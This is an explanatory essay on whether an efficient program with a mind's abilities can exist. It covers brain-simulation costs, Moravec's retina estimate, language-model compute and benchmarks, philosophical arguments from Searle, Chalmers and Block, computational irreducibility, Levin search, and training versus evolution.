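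*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the choice of score explains much of the disagreement. Physics-based models usually score better if only cases where an extreme event happened are counted, while learned models generally do better if false alarms count for more than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score designed to avoid this problem and found that the learned models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

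A local heat record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a harder test. They retrained FourCastNet, a learned model, after removing every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5, the strongest ones, from its data. The retrained model could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from those in other basins.

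### Which case does a brain resemble?

| System | Detailed method | Cheaper method | Saving | Source of the shortcut | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 chip | Switching every transistor | Following the instruction set | About 200,000 times faster (estimate) | The designers' manual | Faults and electrical quirks |
| Small proteins | Molecular dynamics | BioEmu | 10,000–100,000 times less GPU time, after training | Simulations and measurements | Motion, membranes, some shapes |
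| Weather | Fluid equations on a grid | Learned models | About 1,000 times less energy, on a coarser grid | Past weather, partly reconstructed by a physics-based model | Reliability on unprecedented events |

None of the methods in the table reduces computation by anything close to the factor of roughly 10²⁵ that separates a particle-level brain simulation from real time. But the fluid equations reduce it by far more than that, so a reduction of this size is possible when a system has the right kind of scale separation. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are a similar simplification for neurons.

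The chip is the least promising model for a brain, because programmers needed to know what instructions its transistors carry out to write the fast version, and nobody has a manual for a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they had a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects the others. The transistor simulation supports this idea because it works from that sort of list, but it is the slow version.

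Chip designers also have good reasons to keep the levels separate. Without clean logic gates, they couldn't plan a circuit with thousands of transistors, and software written for one copy of the chip might fail on the next. Evolution doesn't involve planning, so it can build on an accident of a neuron's chemistry that helps an animal survive, however untidy the result. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, partly because the two arose so differently.

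In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used random changes and selection to configure an FPGA to tell two tones apart. He gave it no clock and did not require its parts to behave as on-off switches. The evolved circuit worked, but some cells affected the output despite having no chain of connections to it. The circuit also worked less well outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. A simulation that treated its cells as ideal logic gates would have missed part of how it worked.

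Unlike Thompson's first circuit, brains have to keep working through fevers, the loss of cells, and the constant replacement of their molecules. A brain that relied on a fragile physical detail would often fail, so evolution should tend to remove such designs. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures, and got ones that worked in all of those conditions. This gives us a reason to expect that a simpler model of the brain could work, but no way to tell which details to keep.

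If nobody can work out the shortcut from theory, a program might learn it from data, as BioEmu and the weather models did. But BioEmu could learn from runs of the slow simulation, while a particle-level simulation of a brain would take centuries to complete a single step. A learned model of the brain would have to rely on recordings of real neurons, which are still scarce, or on coarser simulations, whose mistakes it would probably copy. Far more data exists on what people say, write and do. A model trained on this data might handle ordinary tasks well and still fail on problems unlike any it had seen, which are the ones that matter most for a would-be superintelligence. FourCastNet failed in this way on storms stronger than those in its training data.

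## Can a program have the abilities of a mind without copying its neurons?

A program can do some of the brain's work without representing any neurons. Robot builders had such programs for simple vision in the 1990s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) used them to estimate how much computation the rest of the brain's work would take. Language models now allow a second comparison, based on abilities closer to what people usually mean by thinking.

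### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, has about 100 million neurons, but it sends its results to the brain along only about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports how the light changes in one patch of the image, which picks out edges and movement. Video programs can detect edges and movement too, so Moravec compared the two:

1. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
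2. The retina makes about a million detections, ten times per second. Matching it takes 100 × 10⁶ × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain's volume is about 100,000 times the retina's.
4. If the rest of the brain does as much work per unit of volume, matching all of it takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

An instruction is one basic operation of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. If an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, the result falls in the lower half of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

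This allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was thinking of efficient programs that imitate the combined output of about a thousand neurons. In an essay for the website Edge, he accepted that modelling every neuron would take more computation but would spare programmers from working out what each circuit does.

The weakest part of the estimate is the step from the retina to the whole brain, where even the volumes are uncertain. Moravec described a retina less than a centimetre square, but anatomists usually give an area of about 11 square centimetres and a thickness of about a quarter of a millimetre. With those figures, the brain is only about 5,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to 5 × 10¹² instructions per second.

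Scaling by the number of neurons gives a still lower estimate of 10¹² instructions per second, because the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Anders Sandberg raised this point in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange between Moravec and several readers. He wrote that it made Moravec's figure too small, but a smaller multiplier would make the figure too large. Sandberg also made a separate estimate by dividing the cortex into 10⁸ columns of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them, and assuming that each link carries 100 spikes per second. At one instruction per spike, this comes to 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

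Moravec had once scaled by neuron count himself and got 10¹³, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In his reply to Sandberg, he defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one and so should maximise the work done per unit of volume. He admitted that his estimate for the brain could be too high if the retina's need to be thin and transparent led evolution to make its circuits unusually compact. It could also be too low if the same constraint ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain uses.

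Carlsmith was wary of such estimates because he was unsure how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, and how closely the retina resembles other parts of the brain.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is about a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with that efficiency. He had no independent evidence for the fraction, and better software soon lowered it. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance. It examined about 20,000 positions per second, while Deep Blue had examined 200 million. By Moravec's reasoning,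 Kasparov's efficiency would now be about one in 300,000.

Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second. If we judged the brain's speed by how fast people do long division, it would be slower than any electronic computer ever built.

A good consumer graphics card can now do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so Moravec was roughly right that cheap machines would reach his figure in the 2020s. But the hardware is useless without a program. The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time that many AI researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge, not computing power. Moravec answered that intelligence needs a lot of both, because most human know-how is unconscious and earlier researchers had tried to capture only its surface.

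### The cost of one token

A language model gets its knowledge by training on an enormous amount of text. It then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs it picks one and adds it to the text.

Most of the calculation consists of weighted sums. Each layer of the model turns one list of numbers into another, and each number in the new list has the form:

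output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + w₃ × x₃ + …

The x's are numbers from the old list. The w's are parameters, whose values the model acquired in training. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so it accounts for two FLOP:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × number of active parameters

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Those are the active ones. The French company Mistral announced an example, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026, and planned to let anyone download its parameters from later that month. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). It therefore needs:

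2 × 49 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP per token

At ten tokens per second, this comes to 10¹² FLOP/s. Ten tokens are about seven English words, so the model would write about three times as fast as people normally speak.

| Calculation | FLOP/s | Compared with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 at ten tokens per second | 10¹² | 1 |
| Moravec's estimate for the brain's abilities | 10¹⁴ | 100 times |
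| Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain's abilities | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 times |
| Neuron-level model of the brain in real time (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 10¹⁹ | 10 million times |
| Particle-level simulation in real time | 10⁴³ | 10³¹ times |

The model also needs less memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes about one terabyte.

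### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 10¹² FLOP/s is for a model that answers immediately and has little text to take into account. A standard model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 4 FLOP per earlier token for each layer and each number in the layer's list. OpenAI published these dimensions for GPT-3, its 2020 model, which had 96 layers and lists of 12,288 numbers, so each earlier token added about 5 million FLOP. After 2,000 tokens, the comparisons added only about 3% to the work done with its 175 billion parameters. After a million tokens, the limit Mistral lists for Large 4, the comparisons in a model of GPT-3's shape would take 13 times as much computation as the parameters. Newer models use shortcuts to reduce the computation for long texts, so GPT-3's numbers don't apply directly to them.

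Models also solve hard problems better if they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token of reasoning takes about as much computation as a token of the answer. Developers can also run a model on the same problem many times and select the best attempt. Suppose that a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, and that the developer runs 100 attempts. Each token of the chosen answer then takes:

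10¹¹ × 100 × 100 = 10¹⁵ FLOP

Producing ten such tokens per second would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's middle estimate for a whole brain. The same model can therefore appear to need far less computation than a brain or somewhat more, depending on how people use it.

Mistral Large 4 is also not the most capable model, though Exame reports that Mistral describes it as close to the leading models in areas such as programming. The companies behind the leading closed models do not disclose how many parameters are active or how much computation an answer takes. Much of the best evidence about abilities therefore comes from systems whose computation outsiders cannot work out. The calculation also leaves out training, which takes vastly more computation than any single answer.

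### What language models can do

Programming provides some of the clearest evidence of ability, because a computer can check the results. In the SWE-bench test, a model receives a real problem report from a public software project and has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that machines can ever have general intelligence, report that the best systems have solved nearly 80% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. Mistral reports that its Large 4 model scored 61.7% on a different programming test, DeepSWE 1.1.

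But OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the models had been trained on those solutions.

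Landgrebe and Smith cite both findings as reasons to distrust high scores, but a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is, while memorised answers make it look better. The audit selected problems that the model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole test or show how many of the model's successes came from memory.

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified and aims to limit memorisation. When it came out in 2025, leading models solved about 23% of it, while comparable models solved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith accept that part of this gap comes from the harder tasks. Scores have since risen, with OpenAI reporting 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

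Tests of knowledge can leak into training data as well. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith describe, researchers hid a wrong option from multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could still guess it. That is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. Rankings based on human preferences can be distorted by selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If scores vary by chance, the highest of 20 will look impressive even when all 20 versions are equally good.

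Newly written problems are better evidence, because no model can have memorised the answers. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with full proofs, enough for a gold medal. This shows real mathematical ability, although olympiad problems are much shorter than most research problems and always have a solution that someone already knows.

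A model can do well on short problems and still be unreliable on long jobs. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time. Checking its work can improve that rate but takes more computation. Landgrebe and Smith cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of what can happen when companies use model-written code. But they also say language models are very effective for programming if people carefully review the results.

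They also have a more general reason to expect failures. Machine learning theory guarantees that a model will do as well in use as in testing only if both involve the same kinds of situation. Human life keeps producing new kinds, so they argue that no amount of past data is enough. This is a good reason not to trust a test score in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't prove that machines cannot cope with novelty, because people also have only past experience to learn from.

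The results put an upper limit on the computation that particular abilities require. If a model reliably does a task with 10¹⁴ FLOP, then 10¹⁴ FLOP is enough for that task, however the brain does it. For tasks such as writing a short program or summarising a report, the amount is tiny compared with what it would take to simulate the brain's neurons, let alone its atoms.

The results don't show how much computation a whole mind would need, because no language model has all the abilities of a mind. For example, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from a year on the job as a new employee would. Developers can give it written notes to consult, but these only partly substitute for learning. Nobody knows whether the missing abilities would take slightly more computation or a million times more. Assuming that they need about as much as the abilities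 already measured would be as risky as Moravec's extrapolation from the retina.

### Does the right behaviour make a mind?

Even if a program could do everything a person can, some philosophers would deny that it had a mind. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers convince them that someone in the room speaks Chinese, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, just as simulating a storm is not enough to make anyone wet.

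Simulating the brain in more detail would not change Searle's answer. He considered a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, and imagined the man running it with water pipes and a valve for each synapse. Searle argued that the man would still understand no Chinese. He could say the same about a simulation of every atom, so by his standard a particle-level simulation would understand no more than an efficient program would.

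Searle's comparison with a storm works for some properties, such as wetness, which a simulated storm lacks. It fails for calculation, because a simulated calculator gives real answers. His argument is about understanding and experience, so it sets no limit on what a program can achieve.

Chalmers disagrees with Searle even about experience. He has argued that any system with the right organisation would have the same experiences as a brain, whatever it is made of. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so when she looks at a red apple afterwards, she still says it looks bright red. If her experience had faded during the operations, she would be completely wrong about it while otherwise thinking normally. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that her experience stays the same.

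If the argument works, it applies to a program that reproduces the brain's organisation in enough detail. A language model's organisation is very different from a brain's, so the argument doesn't show whether such a model has experiences.

### A table of every conversation

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without thinking. Its builders store every sensible conversation up to some length, such as an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It would seem as intelligent as a person for the whole hour, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

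Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, used a similar table to show that computability alone doesn't rule out a program passing the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. People usually decide that someone else is conscious after a short exchange, so he assumed, very generously, that they never need more than 10²⁰ bits of conversation. A table with a reply for every possible conversation up to that length is finite, so a computer could in principle use it, and would then pass the test.

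The problem with the table is that its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so at 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Leaving out the nonsense, as Block did, hardly helps. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a table of sensible conversations would need more entries than there are atoms before the conversations reached 300 letters, or about 60 words.

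A language model can continue a conversation of thousands of words, and the computation grows much more slowly with length than the number of possible conversations does. Each new token requires another pass through the active parameters and comparisons with earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a conversation at most quadruples the total computation. The parameters of Mistral Large 4 fit into about a terabyte, so they cannot contain a stored reply to each of 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the model must work out its replies by some more general method.

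Several of Searle's critics have used this difference to argue that the Chinese room seems mindless because readers imagine something like a lookup table. A program compact enough to run would need to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, which is much of what people expect of a mind. Aaronson calls this reply extremely interesting but doesn't endorse it. It would mean that efficiency could determine which of two systems has a mind, even if both always give the same answers. A program's small size also doesn't show that its general method is anything like human thought.

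If superintelligence is defined by performance, the arguments about understanding and experience don't affect whether a program qualifies. A large enough version of Block's table would count as superintelligent, though nobody could build it.

Aaronson argued that anyone who thinks no program could match human performance has to claim that every program capable of doing so would take an astronomical amount of computation to run or to write. He knew of no compelling evidence for this claim. He also saw little hope of proving it even if it were true, since mathematicians cannot yet prove much better-defined claims about how difficult problems are.

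Language models have since provided some evidence against the claim. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and a program. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A five-minute test is relatively easy, and an expert with a week to ask questions might have reached a different verdict.

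## Is there any guarantee that an efficient program exists and can be found?

Nobody has proved that an efficient program for a mind exists, or that people could find one if it did. A particle-level simulation would do what a mind does, but slowly, and computer scientists have no general method for turning a slow program into a fast one. Even if a fast program exists, it might be so hard to find that nobody ever does.

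### Some slow programs have no fast version

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that, for almost any time limit, there are tasks that some program can finish within the limit but no program can finish much sooner. So no method can greatly speed up every slow program. But the tasks in the proof are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show which useful tasks also can't be sped up much.

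An efficient program may be known for one task but not for a very similar one. Take a two-by-two grid of numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. Its determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 grid, both are sums of more than six billion products. A program can calculate the determinant in fewer than 2,000 operations using Gaussian elimination, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

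In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof, written by one of its Claude models, that no such shortcut exists for methods that use only addition and multiplication. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that proof-checking software accepted the proof but no human mathematician had checked it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. If the proofs are right, changing some minus signs to plus signs removes the shortcut.

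Some physical systems can also be predicted without simulating every step. For example, a formula gives the position of a single planet orbiting a star on any future date, so there is no need to calculate where it is on the days in between. But *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* (2016) proves that no general procedure lets a quantum computer jump exponentially far ahead in every quantum system of a certain simple kind. The proof assumes that two classes of problems are different, as most computer scientists believe. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (2023) argues that doing many operations in parallel would not get around such limits in general. Some systems therefore probably have no shortcut, but these results don't show whether the brain is one of them.

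### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram (2002), in *A New Kind of Science*, called a process computationally irreducible if predicting what it will do takes almost as many steps of computation as the process itself. Wolfram illustrated the idea with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, each identified by a number.

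Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours was 1. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour's old value if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of that value. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, they produce:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
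| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut: when the step number n is a power of two, the row contains exactly two 1s, each n cells from the centre. A program can therefore write down row 1,048,576 without calculating the earlier rows. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for rule 30. To find the value of the centre cell in row one million, a program calculates the rows one after another, which takes up to a trillion cell updates.

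Even rule 30 might have an unnoticed shortcut. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) offered money for settling whether finding the centre cell of row *n* takes work that grows at least in proportion to *n*. Wolfram guesses, in a passage on his book's website, Wolfram Science, that human trains of thought are often irreducible too.

If thinking is irreducible, a program might have to go through every step of a train of thought. Even if it computed every neural step, it could still keep up with a brain, because neurons are much slower than processors. Irreducibility rules out a fast program only if the program can't skip steps at the level of molecules or atoms.

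### Predicting the useful features

A process can also be irreducible in detail while some of its large-scale features are easy to predict. Of the first billion centre cells of rule 30, 500,025,038 are 1s. Someone who guessed "about half" would have been right without calculating any of them, although nobody has proved that the fraction stays near half forever.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such features systematically in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They divided a row into blocks of a few cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, discarding some detail. They then searched for a new rule that predicts how the symbols change. The rule had to give the same result as running the original automaton in full and then replacing the blocks with symbols.

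Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and replaced each group with 1 if all three cells were 1, and with 0 otherwise. The groups then follow rule 128, under which a group stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A solid run of 1s therefore loses one group from each end at every step. We can calculate, without simulating the random-looking detail, that a run of 1,001 groups disappears after 501 steps.

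They found simplified versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was one of the 16 failures, and they didn't know whether this was because of limited computing power or something deeper. Only one of their examples starts from a rule proven to be irreducible, rule 110, and that example is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so it's easy to predict that any copies in the initial row will be gone after the simplified rule's first step.

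*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and attributes irreducibility to a failure to identify the right variables. Its example is air, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure follows a simple law. But people have searched for such variables in rule 30 and found none. Whether a brain has suitable variables is again the question of scale separation, which only experiments on brains can answer.

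A program also doesn't have to predict a brain to match its abilities. If a mathematician's thoughts were irreducible, no program could quickly predict which proof she would write, but a program could still find a different proof of the same theorem.

### What the brain itself proves

A human brain does everything a human mind does with 1.4 kilograms of matter and about 20 watts, so no law of physics can require more than that for human abilities. This does not prove that an efficient digital program exists.

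A physical system's power consumption can be a poor guide to how much arithmetic a digital computer would need to simulate it. A glass of water on a table needs no power supply, but a particle-level simulation of its 2.5 × 10²⁵ atoms would need at least 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s to run in real time. The brain's low power consumption would be just as misleading if thinking depended on the detailed motion of its molecules.

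Evidence that a mind does not depend on molecular detail includes the success of equations that describe whole patches of membrane, and the noise that drowns out such detail. The brain's power consumption of 20 watts only adds to this evidence, by limiting how much information the brain can erase. Engineers could build hardware that works more like a brain, which would weaken the case against artificial minds but would not show that a digital computer could run one quickly.

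### A program that nobody can find

In a footnote, Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the suggestion that an efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist, but finding it might take an exponential amount of computation. In that case, a computer could simulate a human brain efficiently, but perhaps not with any program that people could ever write.

Encryption shows that an efficient program can exist even when there is no known practical way to find it. Suppose someone encrypts a file with a random 256-bit key and then loses the key. There is certainly a short program that contains the key and can decrypt the file in a fraction of a second. But with a good encryption method, nobody knows a much better way to find that program than trying the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

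In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that will always find a fast program if there is one. It works for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number:

1. The computer runs all possible programs at once, giving each one a share of its time.
2. A program that is one bit longer gets half as large a share, so a program of *L* bits gets about 1 part in 2^L.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, the computer checks it.
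4. The computer stops at the first correct answer.

If some program of *L* bits can find and check the answer in *t* steps, the search takes at most about:

2^L × *t* steps

The factor 2^L depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so in theory Levin's search is as fast as the best program for the job, apart from a constant factor. That constant is too large for the search to be useful in practice. A program only 20 characters long has 160 bits, and 2¹⁶⁰ is about 10⁴⁸. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ program steps per second would take more than 10²² years to reach the first step of that program.

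In 2002, Hutter published a version that takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved, plus a fixed but again exponentially large amount of time to search through possible proofs. Both methods also need an exact definition of success. A computer can check a proposed factor of a number by division, but there is no quick calculation for checking whether a program thinks as well as a person.

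A program for a mind would surely be longer than 20 characters. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it contains at most 6 billion bits of instructions for building a body and a brain that can learn. Much of the genome probably has no function, and its instructions work only inside a living cell, so an equivalent program could be much shorter or longer. If the program needed 6 billion bits, 2^L would have about 1.8 billion digits.

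Evolution didn't have to try every possible genome, because selection keeps partial successes. Suppose a searcher has to guess a sequence of 100 bits. If she learns only whether the whole guess is right, she may need 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, or about 10³⁰. If she also learns how many bits are right, she can flip one bit at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish within 100 flips. Kalai's possibility therefore depends on whether a programmer could build a mind through small improvements that each show up in a test, or whether tests would give no sign that a program was nearly right.

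### Evolution as a search

Chalmers argued from evolution that people can find an efficient program. Evolution is a mechanical, unintelligent process, and it produced human-level intelligence. People can probably do the same, since they can plan and can copy what already works.

In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved. Even if intelligence evolved on just one suitable planet in a billion billion, the inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded, so the fact that humans exist reveals little about how much luck it took.

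They also looked for evidence that this selection effect can't explain. Octopuses can solve problems, although their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. Some birds also solve problems well, and their brains evolved separately from primate brains for some 300 million years. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so their cleverness suggests that evolution produces a fair amount of intelligence without extraordinary luck, at least after animals have neurons. It is weaker evidence about the last step to human intelligence, which happened only once.

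Aaronson describes a similar doubt that Kurt Gödel raised in a 1972 letter. Gödel expected a mathematical proof that a human body was extremely unlikely to form from randomly arranged particles, under the laws of physics, within geological time. Aaronson prefers the consensus of biologists, and points out that simulated evolution often solves problems in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with their size. But he adds that theorists are nowhere near being able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a brain to evolve.

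Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. In round figures, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The fastest supercomputer would take more than a million billion years to do this. The estimate could be much too low, because it leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, and modelling each worm's neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take about 40,000 times as much computation. On the other hand, evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and most of those animals contributed nothing to the human brain. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, but Cotra used it as one of several reference points for how much computation it might take to train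 a transformative AI system.

### Training as a search

Developers of language models use a more informative search method than evolution. During training, a program measures how badly the model predicted a piece of text, then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats this with more text. Each step provides a direction for billions of parameters at once, whereas an animal's death provides very little information about which of its genes to change.

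The calculation takes about three times as much work as running the model on the same text, so training needs roughly:

6 × number of active parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Companies rarely disclose these figures, so newer models may have used more.

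| Search or learning process | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Levin's search for a 160-bit program that takes one step | 10⁴⁸ |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Cotra, 2020) | 10⁴¹ |
| Largest published estimate for training one model | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Thirty years of one brain's activity, at Carlsmith's middle estimate | 10²⁴ |

The training run used about 200 trillion times less computation than Cotra's estimate for evolution. It produced a program that can write software and solve many mathematical problems, so finding a program with those abilities does not require a search on evolution's scale. But the run benefited from evolution's search, because it used text written by people with evolved brains. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the run also excludes failed experiments and decades of research into how to train networks.

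A child learns to speak from far less data than a language model needs, and an adult's brain has done perhaps 1/500 as much computation as the largest training run. This suggests that learning can be much more efficient. However, a child starts with a genome shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much of evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP should count toward the child's total.

### How quickly people find cheaper programs

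Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported in 2020 that the computation needed to train a network to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Over 11 years, halving every 14 months reduces the computation by a factor of about 700, while halving every 5 months reduces it by a factor of nearly 90 million.

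Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged the usual interpretation of such figures in 2025. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. After adding estimates from other studies, they could explain a saving in computation of less than 100-fold from 2012 to 2023. They also found that the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more computation in larger models. For very large models, they could explain a saving of about 7,000-fold. The efficiency gained from a discovery can therefore depend heavily on the size of the model.

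Running costs have fallen even less evenly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. Cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower prices, and some models may have trained on the test questions, so these figures overstate how much the programs have improved.

According to all the estimates, the first program with a given ability is usually far from the most efficient one. But researchers can measure efficiency gains only after some program has the ability, and a trend of making existing programs more efficient doesn't guarantee that people will find programs for abilities that no program has yet.

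### Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can obtain the model

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people will never find the missing programs, however fast their computers become. Every program implements a mathematical model, and in their view nobody can obtain an adequate model of a mind, mainly because minds and their surroundings are non-ergodic.

A process is ergodic if the average of one case over a long time equals the average of many cases at one time. If one person rolls a fair die a million times, the rolls average about 3.5, as they do if a million people each roll once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, and a case's past can permanently affect what happens in it.

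Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of gamblers grows by 5% per round. But one good round and one bad round together multiply a gambler's wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% per round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000 but the typical gambler has about 50 cents, so the group's average is a very poor guide to what will happen to most of its members.

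Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning program chooses the model that makes the smallest average error on past data.
2. Learning theory guarantees a small error on future data only if those data come from the same distribution as the past data, with every kind of case equally common in both.
3. Minds and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so their future data always come from a different distribution.
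4. No sample of past behaviour is therefore adequate, and nobody can write down the equations by hand either.
5. So nobody can obtain a model that has all the abilities of a mind.

Some opponents of Landgrebe and Smith appeal to a theorem that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right parameters. They add that it assumes a fixed function and a limited range of inputs, while life keeps changing. They are right that the theorem provides no guarantee. It also doesn't limit the size of the network, so the network required might be too large to build.

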